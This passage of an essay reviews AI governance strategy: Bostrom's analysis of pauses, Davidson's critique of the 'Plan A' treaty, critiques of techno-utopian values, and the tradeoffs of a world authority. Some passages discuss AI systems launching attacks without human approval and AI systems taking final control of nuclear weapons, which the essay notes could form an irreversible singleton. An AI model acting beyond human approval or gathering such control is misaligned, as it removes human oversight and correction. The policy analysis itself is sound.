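Half of the list concerns politics. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse one later, when it would be more useful. If campaigners ask for a pause, don't get it, and no disaster follows, people will take their next warning less seriously. Poor regulation could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. Supporters of AI could unite to defend it, and some opponents could turn violent. A pause that works may also need a system of control that stays in place after it is no longer needed, or may become a permanent ban.

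These are possibilities with no probabilities attached, and one could write an equally long list of ways that hurrying could backfire. Bostrom also mentions some benefits, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative to a pause. The theory of the second best doesn't favour doing nothing, because the present state of affairs isn't anyone's ideal either. It also applies to a partial acceleration, such as hurrying to AGI without being able to pause there.

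The theory does support comparing specific pauses, and Bostrom sorts them by who acts. A leading developer can use some of its lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it avoids many of the dangers on the list, but today's leads are only a few months long. A government can impose a longer pause on its own companies, though with more risk of bureaucracy and of a turn to military work. An international ban could last longest and leave the fewest gaps, but it is also the hardest to end and the most likely to need permanent policing. Bostrom suggests that two countries at a similar stage of AI development might agree on a smaller measure, suspending large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle.

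### A deal that holds for a while

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Tom Davidson, Forethought) argues that Plan A could fail in a way that leaves the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. Under the plan, countries agree to halt software progress just before AI becomes able to improve itself very quickly, but they can keep building chips. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make the burst of self-improvement about five times faster. The burst would therefore be 25 times faster than without the plan if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

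How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. Suppose, for illustration, that the deal leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe if it holds and a 50% risk if it breaks down, and that it has a 48% chance of breaking down. The overall risk would then be about 25%. Two people could agree entirely about how the deal works, yet the one who expects a 75% risk without it should want it and the one who expects 10% should oppose it.

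The planners would deter cheating by putting American data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and Chinese ones in Canada. If either country cheated, the other would destroy its computing power. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking. Here the same fear would protect the cheat, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It might also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that its rival could use to rebuild, which by then would be most of the physical economy. Barrett's climate treaties had the same weakness, since the remaining members did not want to scrap a treaty just because one country had left.

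Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable but also make a false alarm much harder to stop.

Davidson leans towards the opposite order, in which countries stop building chips and let software improve slowly. If this was a mistake, they could build more chips, whereas if they had built too many, they would have to destroy valuable property. But software leaks more easily to secret projects. Davidson isn't sure which order is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

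Supporters of the plan are more confident about imperfect versions of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calling it "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". In a reply to the forum post *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the planners says it would be a significant improvement even if countries agreed only on open research and the threat to computing power, and muddled through everything else.

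Greenblatt and Davidson could both be right, because they have different failures in mind. Governments may still learn something from a deal whose inspections are weak from the start, and it may slow the race a little. A deal is more dangerous if it works well for several years, while the world builds up a large stock of chips, and then collapses.

### Whose goal is it?

A strategy for humanity also needs a goal for humanity. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, who worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, complain that researchers in the field often speak for humanity as a whole while relying on the values of a small and powerful group. They call the dominant outlook techno-utopian. It combines a hope that technology will turn people into something better, a wish to maximise total wellbeing in the universe, and the belief that the far future can outweigh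 nearly everything else.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that this outlook is unusual is partly indirect. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the wider group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of an association of transhumanists, who favour using technology to transform human nature, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither figure measures what most people in the world want, and Cremer and Kemp ask for much more research on that.

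Their point about definitions is stronger. Under Bostrom's early definitions, failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. Extinction in a nuclear war would count, and so would a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress. A planner who accepted this definition might run serious risks to avoid a future that many people would be happy to live in. In a later version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use "response risk" for the danger that the field's recommendations do more harm than good.

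There are good replies to parts of this. An unusual moral view can be correct, as Cremer and Kemp accept. The case for preventing extinction also doesn't depend on techno-utopian values. Ord also appeals to obligations between generations and the virtues of a civilisation, and Jones's case for spending on AI safety works even for people who care only about their own lives. Cremer and Kemp answer that such arguments give nearly everyone a reason to worry about extinction, but not a reason to accept what the field recommends. Bostrom's work supports them here, because counting future people can justify a very long delay, while counting only people alive today often favours a launch within a few years despite a high risk.

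Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse field and more democratic judgement of its proposals. This could produce a better goal, though voters' collective preferences may form a cycle. It would not produce anyone able to pursue that goal worldwide. Even a citizens' assembly that spoke for all of humanity would depend on governments such as those of the United States and China to act on its conclusions.

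### What an ideal plan is good for

Plan A recommends a course of action that its own writers expect nobody to adopt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained why in an interview for Axios' *First look*: "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good". A detailed plan also makes other proposals easier to judge. Alexander suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes to ban data centres or cut safety rules, voters can ask where that leads and whether it is any better than Plan A.

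An ideal plan can also show how much coordination is worth. In Gan's dangerous scenario, a common rule cuts the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, it would justify heavy spending on inspectors, chip tracking and diplomacy. Using the plan as a benchmark in this way doesn't require anyone to believe that governments will adopt the rule.

Alexander's other defence comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and then depends on which plans are already available. This is plausible but hard to test. Two months after Plan A appeared, Amodei published three steps that also end in an agreement with rival governments, but there is no evidence that Plan A influenced him. People can also use a plan for a purpose that its authors reject. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written,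 but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

Plan A describes an ideal in great detail, and Séb Krier objects that it decides too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* insists that the opposite is true. Plan A's deal does leave governments to settle many questions as they arise, but it would be difficult to experiment with moving most of the world's chips to jointly inspected sites.

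Readers who can't bring about Plan A need to know what to do instead. Mowshowitz lists the planners' alternatives. In Plan B the United States sabotages foreign projects to buy time, in Plan C the leading developer uses up its lead working on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. A separate Plan S shuts everything down. Together these plans are more useful than Plan A alone because they offer advice for several levels of cooperation. Dave Friedman would start at an even lower level, with crisis hotlines, human control over nuclear decisions and inspections of a few civilian sites, and would treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

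### Making the assumption true

If good advice fails because there is no single decision-maker to act on it, one response is to create one. Bostrom makes the best-known case for something close to this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance.

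According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something almost everyone condemns, and no one can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

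A small calculation shows why ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose a million people could build a weapon that would end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The yearly chance of disaster is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

If the police stopped 99% of attempts, the risk would fall to about 1% a year, which still adds up to 63% over a century. Bostrom therefore considers extremely effective preventive policing, which could mean watching everybody all the time, as well as effective global governance. The two solve different problems, since a world government with ordinary police would not stop the bomb made of glass and metal, and perfect policing inside every country would not stop one government from attacking another.

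Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a different reason to want more global control. Competition can push the world into a future that almost nobody would have chosen, even if no catastrophe occurs. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, and uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had decided that this was a good idea.

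Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere bad. Strong coordination among many governments could do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as some islanders did before farmers had ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, that minimum is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. To be 99% sure that humanity will choose its future, one would have to put each chance of failure at about 22% or lower.

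Ord's Long Reflection assumes that people can stop and think without losing influence to those who don't. Any one of Assadi's three conditions might make that possible. If none of them holds, the people who reflect longest may have the least influence on what happens.

### The case against a world authority

Assadi doesn't conclude that anyone should build a world government. The most serious danger of one is tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be much more stable than earlier ones. Its subjects would have no foreign country to compare it with or learn from, and its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. An inescapable dystopia is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so a strategy for preventing existential risk has to count this danger among the risks it is meant to prevent.

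A well-meaning world authority could also make mistakes that nobody corrects. When one country adopts a bad policy, others can see the results and avoid it. Robin Hanson, another economist whom Assadi cites, expects large organisations to decay over time unless competition replaces them, and a world government would have no competitors. Bostrom describes a related danger in the paper on AI timing. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may find new reasons to delay again. Rivalry would probably prevent this today, but a single body that controlled timing could keep delaying indefinitely.

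The transition to a single global authority could also be dangerous. Assadi considers two routes, a mostly voluntary transfer of power to international bodies and conquest. The voluntary route is far from complete, since existing institutions rely mainly on offering or withholding benefits such as trade and aid. Conquest could become possible if growth sped up in one country before it did elsewhere. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump by a country that starts at 15% today could give it nearly all of world output. Other powers that foresaw this might attack first or race harder to make the jump themselves.

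Some invented numbers show how these dangers trade off. Suppose the divided world has a 30% chance of eventually suffering an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that creating a world authority carries a 5% risk of a catastrophic war, and that a successful authority leaves a 5% risk from everything except its own tyranny. If $t$ is the chance that it becomes a permanent tyranny, the chance of a good outcome is

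$$0.95\times0.95\times(1-t).$$

This exceeds 70% only if $t$ is below about 22%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of $t$, which would depend heavily on who created the authority and how. The calculation also omits failed attempts, which could cause the war without producing the authority.

Plan A ends with a partial version of the same idea. Once governments are certain that their AI systems are trustworthy, perhaps around 2040, they give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still run everyday policy. Alexander says this removes the risks of treaty breakdown and nuclear war, both of which come from human misbehaviour. If the systems acted together, they would be close to a singleton, and a mistake about their trustworthiness could be impossible to reverse.

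Assadi thinks that strengthening coordination between governments may be more promising than a world government. Coordination can work without a central power, as it did among the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s. They divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones and had a reason to watch for cheats. Countries could deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they broke a treaty. More speculatively, rivals might jointly build robots that enforce an agreement automatically, which would help with the commitment problem that Fearon described.

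Such machines would need code that both sides could trust. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write warhead-checking software that looked trustworthy to expert readers but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make a detector accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.
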